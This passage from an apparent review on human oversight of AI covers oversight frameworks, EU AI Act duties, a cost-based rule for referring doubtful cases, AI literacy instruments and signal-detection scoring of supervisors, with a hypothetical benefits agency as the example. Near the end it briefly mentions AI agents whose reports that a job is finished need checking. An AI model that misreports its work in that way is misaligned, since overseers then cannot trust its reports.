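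*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions in a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, a person must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct picture of the situation, and must coordinate with others who share the task. The intervention must also be feasible, which depends on the effort, cost and delay it involves.

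The framework separates three kinds of oversight by what each can see:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. A radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns over days or weeks. A designer notices that a model's accuracy is falling and retrains it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces the law and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

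This division limits what anyone can fairly expect of a single supervisor. Suppose a benefits system wrongly recommends refusal for 12% of one group of claimants and 8% of another. An officer who sees thirty files a week is unlikely to detect the difference, however well she understands bias. An analyst with the whole agency's records could find it in an afternoon. AI courses often teach about biased training data, but an officer can seldom recognise its effects in her own files.

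She may still be the first to suspect a problem. In the framework, someone in real-time oversight can flag a risk to people in systemic oversight, who may be able to fix the cause. If she only corrects the file in front of her, the system will omit the next doctor's letter too.

Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two designated overseers. They also warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and that organisations may blame individual overseers for failures they had no power to prevent. These warnings are based on reasoning about how oversight can fail and do not show how often it does.

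### How questioning, escalating and overriding come apart

Questioning, escalating and overriding an AI-supported decision are separate abilities, and a supervisor can have one without the others. Questioning only requires the supervisor to make a judgement, which by itself changes nothing for the claimant.

To override a decision, the supervisor also needs a better answer. This is easy when there are only two options, since the alternative to a wrong refusal is approval. But if the system proposes a weekly payment of €212 and the officer sees that it has left out a dependent child, she still has to calculate the right amount. Someone who is good at spotting errors may be poor at correcting them, just as readers who notice a clumsy translation often can't produce a better one.

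Escalating a case requires less knowledge of the right answer than other supervisory tasks do, but more self-knowledge. The officer has to recognise that she can't settle the case, know who can, and explain her doubt clearly enough that her colleague doesn't have to start again. A trainee in her second month may do this very well, even though she could safely override almost no decisions, while an experienced officer may do it badly because asking for help embarrasses him.

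Article 14(4) covers questioning and overriding but does not mention referring a doubtful case to a colleague. The nearest duty is in Article 26(5), which requires deployers to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend the system, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents certain serious risks. Because that duty concerns faults in the system, it does not help an officer who is unsure about an undated doctor's letter. Article 26(2) would help if the "necessary support" it requires includes a senior colleague the officer can consult.

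### A rule for referring doubtful cases

How doubtful a case must be before the officer refers it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the agency rates the harm of accepting a wrong recommendation at 5, of overriding a right one at 1, and of referring a case at 0.4. The last figure covers the senior colleague's time and the claimant's wait. Suppose also that the colleague always decides correctly.

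Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong. The expected loss is 5*p* from accepting it, 1 − *p* from overriding it, and 0.4 from referring it. Accepting has a lower expected loss than referring when *p* is below 8% (5*p* < 0.4), and overriding does when *p* is above 60% (1 − *p* < 0.4). Between 8% and 60%, the officer should refer the case.

| Chance of error | Cost of accepting | Cost of overriding | Cost of referring | Cheapest choice |
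|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.40 | Accept |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Refer |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Refer |
| 70% | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Override |

If she could not refer cases, she should start overriding at about 17%, where accepting and overriding cost the same. The range for referral shrinks as referral becomes more expensive. If a backlog raises its cost to 0.7, she should accept below 14% and override above 30%. If it costs more than about 0.83, she should never refer a case.

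Under the rule, a supervisor who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones should refer every case if the system is wrong in one out of ten, because each file has a 10% chance of error as far as she can tell. She then adds only delay. A supervisor adds value by finding evidence that moves a case out of the middle range.

A simple check for medical letters that the summary omits can do this. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that 30% of files with a wrong recommendation contain an omitted letter, as do 2% of files with a right one. She will find 30 omitted letters among the wrong recommendations and 18 among the right ones. When she finds one, the chance of error is 30 in 48, or about 63%, and she should override the recommendation. When she finds none, the chance falls to 70 in 952, or about 7%, and she should accept it. She would learn much more by reading the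 letter than by only noticing that it was omitted.

The weight given to each outcome is a matter of policy and may need to vary between decisions. The agency should set it rather than leave it to each officer. A wrong refusal can leave a family without income, while a wrong approval costs public money that the agency may recover. The agency might therefore give more weight to accepting a wrong refusal, which would lead officers to refer refusals at a lower level of doubt. Officers will not calculate percentages for every file, but the agency can turn the rule into plain instructions, such as "refer any refusal where a medical document has no date".

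### Four supervisors

Separating AI literacy from competence to supervise is useful only if it helps an employer deal with real people. In a hypothetical example, four officers each handle 2,000 claims a year with a system that is wrong in 200 of each officer's claims.

**The literate officer who defers** has full marks in AI but signs everything. With the costs above, a year of his decisions costs 200 × 5, or 1,000, whereas referring every file would have cost 800. To find out what he lacks, the agency can give him some of the same files without the recommendations. If he decides them correctly, he knows the rules but goes wrong when he sees the system's answer. A procedure that makes him record his own view first is then likely to help more than further lessons about AI.

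It is debatable whether a claims reviewer who can spot errors but doesn't is competent. In one sense, he has the ability and fails to use it. Gaube and colleagues count willingness as part of a person's capability to intervene. That view is more useful to an employer, because claimants gain nothing from an ability the reviewer doesn't use.

**The expert who knows nothing about AI** has decided claims for twenty years and opens every attachment, so she finds the doctor's letter. But she may treat the system as she would a human clerk. A careful clerk who left out a letter probably judged it irrelevant, and one who quoted a rule had probably looked it up. Neither inference is safe with an AI summary. She will be good at catching errors she can see in the file, but less good at judging a risk score whose inputs she can't inspect. A short briefing on how this particular system fails might be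 all she needs.

**The able officer without authority** spots the error and knows the right decision. She can question the recommendation and escalate it, but only her manager can override it, and he rarely does. Giving her another certificate would not help the claimant. Competence to supervise therefore depends partly on the post, since she would become an effective supervisor as soon as the agency gave her the power to override. She may also be blamed for the refusal if her signature is on it.

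**The officer who is sceptical of everything** overrides all 2,000 recommendations. He makes no over-reliance errors and is thoroughly aware of automation bias, so he satisfies Article 14(4)(b) better than anyone else in the office. But he also reverses 1,800 correct recommendations, at a cost of 1,800, the highest of the four. A milder sceptic who refers everything has a calculated cost of 800, but the actual cost is rather higher because the senior colleague has 2,000 extra files to read.

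An employer who looked only at AI knowledge would rank the deferential officer above the expert.

### Is AI literacy necessary, sufficient or neither?

The best argument that AI literacy is sufficient is that employers mostly train professionals who already know their jobs and have authority to decide. These professionals may lack only knowledge of AI, so supplying it would complete their competence. The expert officer fits this description well, which is a fair reason to offer her a course.

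But the argument shows only that AI literacy can be the one thing a professional still lacks. The deferential officer understands AI, and may also know the benefit rules and have full authority, yet he still signs wrong refusals. Any professional can lack self-control, willingness or time, so AI literacy is not sufficient even for people who are good at their jobs.

The claim that AI literacy is necessary is stronger. A supervisor rarely has time to check everything, so she needs some idea of how the system tends to fail in order to decide where to look. She also needs to know roughly how often it is wrong to judge whether a mild doubt is worth a referral. Article 14(4)(a) similarly requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limitations.

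An officer who decides each claim from the file, and only then compares her answer with the recommendation, needs no knowledge of AI to supervise the system. If her own decisions are reliable, she will catch the system's mistakes where the two answers differ. But she saves almost no time, and the agency presumably bought the system to save time. Her method also fails for tasks a person cannot do alone, such as estimating the risk of default from thousands of past loans.

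On balance, AI literacy is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for competent supervision. In practice, however, supervisors need some knowledge of the particular system when they have to choose which outputs to check or cannot see what an output is based on. This knowledge is narrower than what most definitions of AI literacy describe, and an officer might learn it better from an hour reviewing last month's errors than from a general course.

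AI courses may be worth recommending even if AI literacy is neither necessary nor sufficient for good supervision. Exercise is neither necessary nor sufficient for a long life, but doctors rightly recommend it because it improves the odds. AI literacy might likewise make good supervision more likely among people who also have the job knowledge, the authority and the time. Testing whether it does, and by how much, requires experiments and a way to measure AI literacy.

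## How AI literacy is tested

Researchers measure AI literacy mainly with self-report scales, in which people rate their own ability, and knowledge tests, which ask questions about AI that have right and wrong answers. An employer can give either to a thousand people in a day without watching any of them work. Scores from the two correlate only weakly, so it matters which one an employer uses.

Most of the early instruments were questionnaires. Lintner (2024), in *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, found 16 scales, the oldest from 2021. Thirteen relied on self-report and only three tested performance. Most had good internal consistency, meaning that a person's answers to different items fitted together. But few developers had checked whether people got a similar score when they retook the scale, and none had studied measurement error. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate, because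 someone who overrates herself on one item will probably do so on the next.

### Asking people to rate themselves

The AI Literacy Scale (AILS) has 12 statements about awareness, use, evaluation and ethics, which people rate on a seven-point scale. Its developers used answers from 325 members of the general public to check that the scale measures what it should. The Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL) has 31 statements about technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. The 415 adults in its original sample took less than six minutes on average to complete it.

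The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) is longer, with 34 statements rated from 0 to 10, and was validated with a sample of 300 adults. It also covers people's confidence that they can solve problems with AI and manage their emotions when using it. The ten-item short version by Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) has one statement about the ability to assess the advantages and disadvantages of using an AI.

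A benefits officer might give herself 8 out of 10 for that statement because she knows more than the colleague at the next desk. Another might give herself 5 because she knows less than her sister, who is a programmer. Both could be answering honestly, even though the second officer could know more than the first.

In *MAILS*, Carolus, Koch and colleagues (2023) give personnel selection as one reason a valid measure of AI literacy is needed. A self-report scale is poorly suited to that purpose, since candidates who want the job have a reason to rate themselves highly.

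### Questions with right answers

Marie Hornberger and colleagues published one of the three performance-based tests in Lintner's review. The test has 30 multiple-choice questions and one sorting task, and 1,286 university students took it for the validation. In one question, students choose which of four research fields is also a subfield of AI. The right answer is natural language processing, and the wrong ones include blockchain and bioinformatics.

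The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) has 20 multiple-choice questions. *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) bases the test on the four dimensions of Ng and colleagues' scheme and reports its validation with 355 students in higher education. Some questions test vocabulary, such as what a "token" is. Another resembles the benefits officer's problem with the missing doctor's letter. In it, an AI tool has summarised a research paper, and the test-taker must choose whether to accept the summary, ask the tool for more detail, compare the summary with the original paper, or have a second AI tool summarise the paper too.

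In the developers' trial, 72% of students answered this question correctly. An officer who chooses the original paper knows, in principle, how to find the missing letter. But she has no paper to read and no error to find, so the question tests the lower levels of Miller's pyramid.

In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) present the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), a test for adults in general. They gathered 282 questions from existing tests and online courses, then cut them to 107 and finally to 51, which take about 22 minutes. Some questions are factual, such as "What is a 'prompt'?", while others describe a short case. Twelve come from quizzes on three online learning platforms, including AI Campus, so people who completed those courses may have seen some of the questions before.

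A 12-question short form, AICOS-S, followed in 2026. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of instruments for measuring competent use of generative AI, reports that the developers of AICOS-S also published norms, which show how a score compares with other people's. The median among German-speaking adults was 8 out of 12.

| Instrument | Type | Length | Validation sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILS | Self-report | 12 statements | 325 members of the public |
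| SNAIL | Self-report | 31 statements | 415 adults |
| MAILS | Self-report | 34 statements | 300 adults |
| Hornberger's test | Knowledge | 31 questions | 1,286 university students |
| GLAT | Knowledge | 20 questions | 355 students |
| AICOS | Knowledge | 51 questions | 514 German-speaking adults |
| AICOS-S | Knowledge | 12 questions | 2,131 German-speaking adults |

*Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)* describes a shorter version of Hornberger's test, with a sample of 1,465 university students. Klein-Avraham and colleagues developed a more unusual test, which has 26 questions and was validated on 800 adults in Israel. It includes "epistemic" knowledge, which concerns how to interpret information an AI has produced. Verí reports that people who scored higher on these questions trusted generative AI less. Lower trust might help a supervisor who trusts her system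 too much, but could make an already sceptical supervisor reject more correct outputs.

### How far self-ratings match test scores

Markus and colleagues gave their 514 adults both AICOS and the short version of MAILS. The two scores correlated at .04 on a scale from −1 to 1, so knowing one was almost no help in predicting the other. AICOS scores correlated much more strongly, at .58, with scores on a set of questions from two other knowledge tests.

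Suppose an agency picks the half of its staff who rate themselves highest. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .04 means that about 51% of those it picks would also be in the top half on the knowledge test, compared with 50% if it picked at random. With another knowledge test that had a correlation of .58 with self-ratings, the figure would be about 70%.

Random error in the two instruments does not explain the gap, since a standard correction for it raises the correlation only from .04 to .05. Markus and colleagues counted the low correlation in favour of AICOS, because they had expected tested and self-rated literacy to be different things and had decided beforehand that a correlation above .20 would count against the test. Two of the three researchers had also helped to develop MAILS.

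The short form gave almost the same result, a correlation of .05. Verí combined these two correlations with a third, .21, from the validation of the short MAILS among 120 German-speaking adults. The pooled correlation was .055 (95% interval −.047 to .156). Even at the top of that interval, only about 55% of the people whose self-ratings were in the top half would also score in the top half on the test.

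The evidence for this estimate is weaker than three studies and 2,765 participants suggest. All three studies come from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire with German-speaking adults, so they cannot show whether another self-report scale would do better. The AICOS-S study also accounts for 77% of the weight in the pooled figure, and its reported results are inconsistent. It gives a correlation of .05 with a *p*-value of .11, but with all 2,131 participants that correlation should give a *p*-value of about .02. The numbers would be consistent if only about 1,000 people had taken both instruments, or if the correlation were nearer .035. Verí kept the published correlation and disclosed the problem. Without this study, the interval runs from −.747 to .828, so the correlation could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive.

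A defender of self-report could object that the questionnaires and the tests measure different things. Someone may correctly report that she uses AI well every day and still be unable to explain how a model learns.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, partly answer this. They wrote a questionnaire and a knowledge test for the same framework and gave both to 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The 12 correlations between the four parts of the questionnaire and the three parts of the test ranged from .07 to .24. Teachers' ratings of how well they evaluate AI correlated at only .10 with their scores on evaluating what AI can do. The match is somewhat better than in the German samples but still too weak for judging individuals.

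Employers also can't correct self-ratings by subtracting a fixed amount, because people err in both directions. Zhang and colleagues sorted the teachers into six groups by their pattern of scores. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but did worse on the test, and another of 59 rated themselves low although their test scores were near average. When the researchers separated teachers who had already studied AI from those who had not, they found a group that mildly overestimated itself only among those who had studied it. Courses may raise confidence faster than knowledge, or confident teachers may be more likely to sign up for courses. A one-time survey can't show which explanation is right.

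### What the knowledge tests predict

Knowledge tests are better evidence of knowledge, but employers mostly want to know how well people do their work. Markus and colleagues, who developed AICOS, tested what they call its predictive validity by giving participants five technical quiz questions in the same online session. Quiz scores correlated with AICOS scores at .42, which shows that people who do well on one set of questions about computing tend to do well on another. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge often has only a weak link with behaviour, and they recommend adding practical tasks.

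In a harder test of GLAT, Jin and colleagues showed 83 students with backgrounds in medicine, nursing or other healthcare three charts about how nurses had worked together in a simulated ward. The students wrote a short account of what the charts showed and answered six questions about them. They then repeated both tasks with new data and a chatbot's help.

Students with higher GLAT scores did better with the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their unaided performance and their general skill at reading charts. A GLAT score one standard deviation higher was associated with a task score 0.22 standard deviations higher (*p* = .040). With so few students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.43. Skill at reading charts had a larger estimated effect, 0.32. Students' ratings of their own ChatGPT skills did not significantly predict their results, and the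 estimate was slightly negative.

This is evidence that a literacy test can predict something other tests don't, though knowledge of the task itself seemed to matter at least as much. Jin and colleagues also conclude that improving literacy directly affects how well people work with these tools. Their experiment can't establish that, because they didn't train anyone. Students who reason well may do better on both GLAT and the charts.

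The task also differs from supervision. The students used a chatbot to understand something, and the researchers had designed the chatbot to make fewer errors than usual. They did not plant mistakes in its answers or measure whether students rejected the bad ones, so a student could do very well by asking good questions and believing all its answers.

### Scenarios in a Navy training programme

In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) used a robotics course for the US Navy to compare a general AI literacy test with practical work. They first used Hornberger's test almost unchanged, and found that some questions had little to do with the trainees' future jobs and others were out of date. Candidates who knew what current systems can do would have lost marks on two of the outdated questions, one based on the idea that people could unmask an AI by making ironic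 remarks and the other on the idea that humans were better than AI at proving mathematical theorems.

The researchers dropped 17 questions and wrote 13 new ones for the second group of 13 trainees. The trainees improved markedly on short quizzes about each unit of the course but not significantly on the revised literacy test. They did worse on the test's questions about data after the course than before. Bogart and colleagues explain that the course gave practice in handling data without stressing the terms used in the questions. The trainees' quiz scores may overstate how much they learned, however, because they answered the same questions before and after each unit.

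The course ended with a competition in which the trainees and five other service members did practical tasks and answered multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. In one question, an AI model predicts failures of aircraft landing gear, and its users compare the predictions with engineers' reports. Many of the reports give only the label "mechanical issue". Participants must recognize that such vague labels may stop the model from learning useful patterns.

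Ten people had complete results. The table shows how strongly their scores on the revised literacy test and on the scenario questions correlated with their performance on three practical tasks.

| Task | Revised literacy test | Scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their choices in writing | .24 | .70 |
| Selecting and labelling images to train an object detector | .43 | .61 |
| Collecting and describing a set of images | .51 | .39 |

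The scenario questions predicted performance on two of the tasks better than the literacy test did, but the literacy test was the better predictor for the third. Bogart and colleagues write that this third task was the written explanations, but their figures show that it was the image collection.

With only ten people, the true correlation behind the .70 could plausibly be anywhere from about .13 to .92. The researchers also wrote the scenario questions around the themes of their own course, and only afterwards decided to propose them as a literacy test. They don't yet know whether the questions worked because of the naval setting or because they asked people to analyse a problem instead of recalling a definition. If the setting was the reason, other employers will need a separate test for each occupation.

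### Asking about habits

Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) returned to self-report in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, but their 13-item scale is more about what people tend to do with AI output than how able they think they are. It covers verification, motivation to understand how AI works, and reflection on AI's wider effects. They developed it over six studies with 1,341 participants.

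In the last study, participants judged statements from a chatbot as correct, incorrect or unsure. Some statements came with a working link to relevant evidence. Others had no link, a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Each additional point on the scale was associated with about seven percentage points more accuracy. The relationship was clear but modest, since differences in scale scores accounted for only 6% of the variation in accuracy. If the agency in the earlier example picked the people who scored in the top half on this scale, about 58% of them would be in the top half for accuracy.

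Where the link was relevant, high scorers did only slightly better than others, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Where useful evidence was missing, each additional point on the scale was associated with an increase in accuracy of about ten percentage points. Lau and colleagues infer that high scorers looked elsewhere, although participants had been told they did not need other tools. A benefits officer with that habit would be more likely to open attachments that the summary doesn't mention.

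However, when evidence was missing, the scoring counted "unsure" against a participant just as it did a wrong answer. Someone who always gives a definite answer could therefore score well in this experiment and still be poor at judging when to escalate a decision.

The result complicates the case against self-report. People seem to be poor judges of how much they know about AI, but they may be somewhat better at reporting whether they check things. However, the study's participants had little to gain from claiming good habits, and people may be less honest when a job depends on the answer.

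### What a score can support

A self-rating can support claims about confidence. If most officers in an agency rate themselves low, many may want training or hesitate to challenge the system, which is useful for a manager to know. Verí also considers self-report appropriate for measuring confidence or reported practice. A rise in self-ratings after a course shows that people feel more able, and the course provider can fairly report it that way.

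A higher score on a knowledge test is evidence that one group knows more about AI than another, provided that the questions are current and suit the people taking them. Zhang and colleagues doubt that some of GLAT's more technical questions suit schoolteachers, who may not know the terms but may still use AI sensibly in class. If benefits officers' scores do not change after a course, the test may have missed what they learned, as perhaps happened in the Navy programme.

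Claims about individuals need more care. Given the reliability and spread of scores that Markus and colleagues report, two people's AICOS scores must differ by about nine marks out of 51 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If one job candidate scores 33 and another 29, an agency learns little from this about which of them knows more. GLAT is most precise for people somewhat below average, so it is better for finding who needs a basic course than for choosing the best of several strong candidates.

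There is less evidence that test scores predict performance. Jin and colleagues' experiment supports a modest link between GLAT scores and work done with a chatbot, and Lau and colleagues' supports a modest link between reported habits and fact-checking. Neither group studied professionals deciding cases in their own field with an AI recommendation they had the authority to override. Scores are therefore a weak basis for expecting good supervision or for ruling someone out, particularly someone who has decided claims for twenty years.

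The gap is even wider for AI agents. None of the instruments in Verí's review tests all the skills needed to control them, such as limiting what an agent may do and checking whether it has finished a job it reports as done. Verí suggests assessing knowledge, verification, reliance and practical control separately, so that a high mark for knowledge cannot make up for failing to check a claim. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions about staff, but the reasoning also applies to the benefits office. To find out whether an officer who scored 12 out of 12 on AICOS-S opens the attachments, the agency has to give her a work-sample test with realistic files and some wrong recommendations.

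## How competence to supervise can be tested

A work-sample test of supervision is harder to score than to create. The examiner knows which of the AI's recommendations are wrong, but an officer can still get a respectable result without examining any files.

Each file has four possible outcomes, since the advice is right or wrong and the officer accepts or overrides it.

| | Officer accepts | Officer overrides |
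|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | False alarm (under-reliance) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Miss (over-reliance) | Hit (correct override) |

"Hit", "miss" and "false alarm" come from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out signals from background noise. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies the terms to airport security officers, who decide within seconds whether a bag may contain a weapon. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, for whom the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. A poor test result may still be due to the screen, since an officer whose screen doesn't open attachments will miss the doctor's letter however skilled she is.

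### What the officer would have decided alone

An officer who accepts a correct refusal may have checked it carefully, or she may have signed without looking. To separate the AI's influence from the person's own view, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide each case first, then show them the advice and let them revise their decision. They use only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ, and calculate two measures:

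- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps the first answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose an officer initially disagrees with the system on 30 files. She is wrong on 20 of them and switches to its answer on 15 of those, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. She is right on the other 10 and keeps her answer on 6, so her relative self-reliance is 60%. A perfect supervisor would score 100% on both measures.

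Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (*p* = .05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

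The 71.9% means that participants without highlights switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They switched to right advice almost as often, 29.6% of the time, so they were apparently sticking to their first answers whatever the AI advised. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice fairly well. With highlights the gap was wider, at 30.6% for wrong advice and 38.9% for right advice, which is better evidence that people were telling good advice from bad. An employer should therefore read the two measures together, because an officer who rarely changes an answer will score well on self-reliance even without recognising wrong advice.

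Researchers have not agreed on how to count these cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used only the advice and the final decision, ten used Schemmer's approach, and two used a scheme based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. The approaches differ, for example, when an officer who would have wrongly refused a claim anyway signs a refusal that the AI also recommended. Measures that use only the advice and the final decision count this as over-reliance. Schemmer's measures exclude it because the AI did not change her mind, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise holds that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start.

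Leaving such cases out of the score helps with diagnosis, because this officer needs to learn the benefit rules rather than how to resist an AI system. But a score that excludes them would be misleading on its own, because the claimant loses his benefit either way.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's performance with the best result anyone could get by combining their own first judgement with the AI's recommendation. This may be a better standard than perfection, because if neither the officer nor the system has any information showing that a letter is forged, combining their judgements won't reveal it.

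A test that records an officer's decision before showing the system's recommendation also changes the task. An officer who has just written "approve" will probably notice when the system recommends refusal, whereas at work she may see the recommendation before she opens the file. The measures suit an agency whose procedure already requires officers to decide first, but elsewhere they may overstate how well staff supervise the system.

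### Detecting errors and being willing to override

Signal detection theory needs no first decision. It starts from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor overrides, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right outputs that she overrides. From these an examiner calculates sensitivity, *d′*, and the decision threshold, *c*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

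The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity is zero when a person overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, and rises as she gets better at telling them apart. The threshold is high when she needs a lot of doubt before overriding and negative when she overrides readily. The formulas assume that she feels some amount of doubt about each file, and that these amounts follow one bell curve for right outputs and another of equal width for wrong ones.

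Suppose three officers each decide the same 200 claims, and the AI is wrong on 20 of them. Overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. As before, accepting a wrong recommendation does 5 units of harm and overriding a right one does 1.

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, of 20 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Right outputs overridden, of 180 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
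| Hit rate *H* | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate *F* | 10% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Correct final decisions | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.5 | 1.8 | Undefined |
| Threshold *c* | 0.5 | 1.4 | Undefined |
| Total harm | 58 | 72 | 100 |

B has the highest final accuracy and A the lowest, below even C, who never overrides anything. A nevertheless causes the least total harm, and C the most. A makes 26 mistakes to C's 20, but 18 of hers are wrong overrides, which do little harm, while all of his are errors that he let through.

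B distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones at least as well as A, but he requires too much evidence before overriding. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best point at which to override. With these costs, an officer should override once the evidence in a file is 1.8 times as likely to occur with a wrong output as with a right one. (The system is right nine times as often as it is wrong, and 9 × 1 ÷ 5 = 1.8.) This is equivalent to overriding when the chance of error passes 17%. Under the theory, the best threshold is about 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. A's actual threshold is close to her best one, but B's is 1.4.

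If B lowered his threshold to 0.3 without getting better at detecting errors, he would catch about 14 of the 20 and wrongly override about 20 correct outputs. His total harm would fall from 72 to about 49, the lowest of the three, even though his accuracy would drop from 92% to 87%. His manager could probably achieve more by telling him when the agency wants an override than by sending him on a course about AI errors.

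These scores are uncertain because each officer saw only 20 errors. A's true hit rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%, and B's from 15% to 52%. The difference between their *d′* scores is less than half its standard error, which is too small to justify ranking them. The order reverses under *A′*, another measure that combines hits and false alarms, with A scoring 0.85 and B 0.81. According to *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, researchers commonly use *A′* in certifying airport screeners and assessing their competence.

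Officer C's *d′* cannot be calculated directly, because *z* is infinite at 0%. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues recommend for short tests, adds half a case to each count of overrides and one case to each total. It gives C a *d′* of about 0.8, though he has shown no ability to detect wrong outputs. The correction distorts his score because the test contains nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones. An examiner should therefore report the four counts beside any *d′*.

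None of these scores covers escalation. Suppose Officer D overrides nothing but refers 40 files to a senior colleague, including 14 of the 20 wrong ones. If each referral counts as 0.4 units and the colleague always decides correctly, D's total is 16 for the referrals plus 30 for the six missed errors, or 46. D does better than the other three officers despite a hit rate of zero. A test with only "accept" and "override" buttons would either fail D or force D to guess.

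### Agreeing more without detecting more

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which better results came mostly from greater agreement with the AI. In it, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers, and the AI's overall advice was right for 75% of the cars. One group saw only that advice. Another also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details, with a written explanation for each. Two other groups saw the advice with either the separate verdicts or the explanations, but not both.

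The researchers define appropriate reliance as a correct final decision. The table compares the group that saw the least with the group that saw the most. The last two rows are calculated from each group's pooled figures.

| | Overall advice only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Wrong advice overridden (*H*) | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right advice overridden (*F*) | 32.2% | 22.6% |
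| Sensitivity *d′* | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Threshold *c* | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Sensitivity barely changed, while the threshold nearly doubled. People who saw more information overrode the AI less often, whether its advice was right or wrong. Agreeing with the AI more often raised their accuracy because it was right three times out of four, but accepting all of its advice would have raised their accuracy further, to 75%.

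If missed errors were five times as harmful as wrong overrides, the extra information would have slightly increased the harm, from about 95 to 98 units per 100 cars. Those weights come from the example of the imaginary benefits agency, but they show that an improvement in appropriate reliance can depend on counting all mistakes equally.

The fall in correct overrides is less certain than the rise in acceptance. The differences between the four groups in handling wrong advice could have been due to chance (*p* = .22). When Mishra and colleagues combined the groups, the rate of correct overrides was 35.8% among people who saw the separate verdicts and 41.9% among those who did not (*p* = .04).

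The effect came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, showing the verdicts cut correct overrides from 37.5% to 25.0%, although the researchers had designed the study so that agreement did not predict accuracy. Both verdicts came from the same AI model, so they could easily share a mistake. A screen that shows "documents: refuse" and "rules: refuse" might mislead a benefits officer in the same way if one model produced both lines. An agency that judged this screen by final accuracy alone could mistake its officers' greater willingness to agree with the AI for better supervision.

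### When the AI can pass the test

At work, an officer may also have an AI assistant that she can question, and a realistic test might let her use it, but the assistant may then pass the test for her. Peh and colleagues have worked out how much this matters. They have a commercial interest in the subject because their employer, the Straits Institute for Applied AI, is developing a test of this type, the SIAA Standard.

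They define a task's "AI floor" as the pass rate of the best strategy that takes almost no effort or skill, such as pasting the task into the assistant and sending back its reply. Let *g* be the floor and *S* the chance that a candidate has the skill that the task requires. If candidates without the skill always fall back on that strategy, the chance of passing is

*P* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*S*

With a floor of 50%, a weak candidate with a 20% chance of having the skill passes 60% of the time, and a strong one with an 80% chance passes 90% of the time. The floor halves the difference between them, from 60 points to 30. To measure people as precisely as with no floor, the examiner needs (1 + *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*) times as many tasks, where *g* is the floor, at least for candidates whose ability matches the tasks' difficulty. That is about 1.2 times as many for a floor of 10%, 1.7 times for 25% and three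 times for 50%.

The argument applies strongly to tests of supervision, where the easiest strategy is to accept everything. If the system is right on 90% of files and the examiner counts correct final decisions, accepting everything scores 90%. With a floor that high, the test needs 19 times as many files. Officer C's respectable score was this floor. The formula does not describe Officer A, who fell below the floor by overriding correct outputs. Scoring hits and false alarms separately solves much of the problem, because someone who accepts everything then has no hits.

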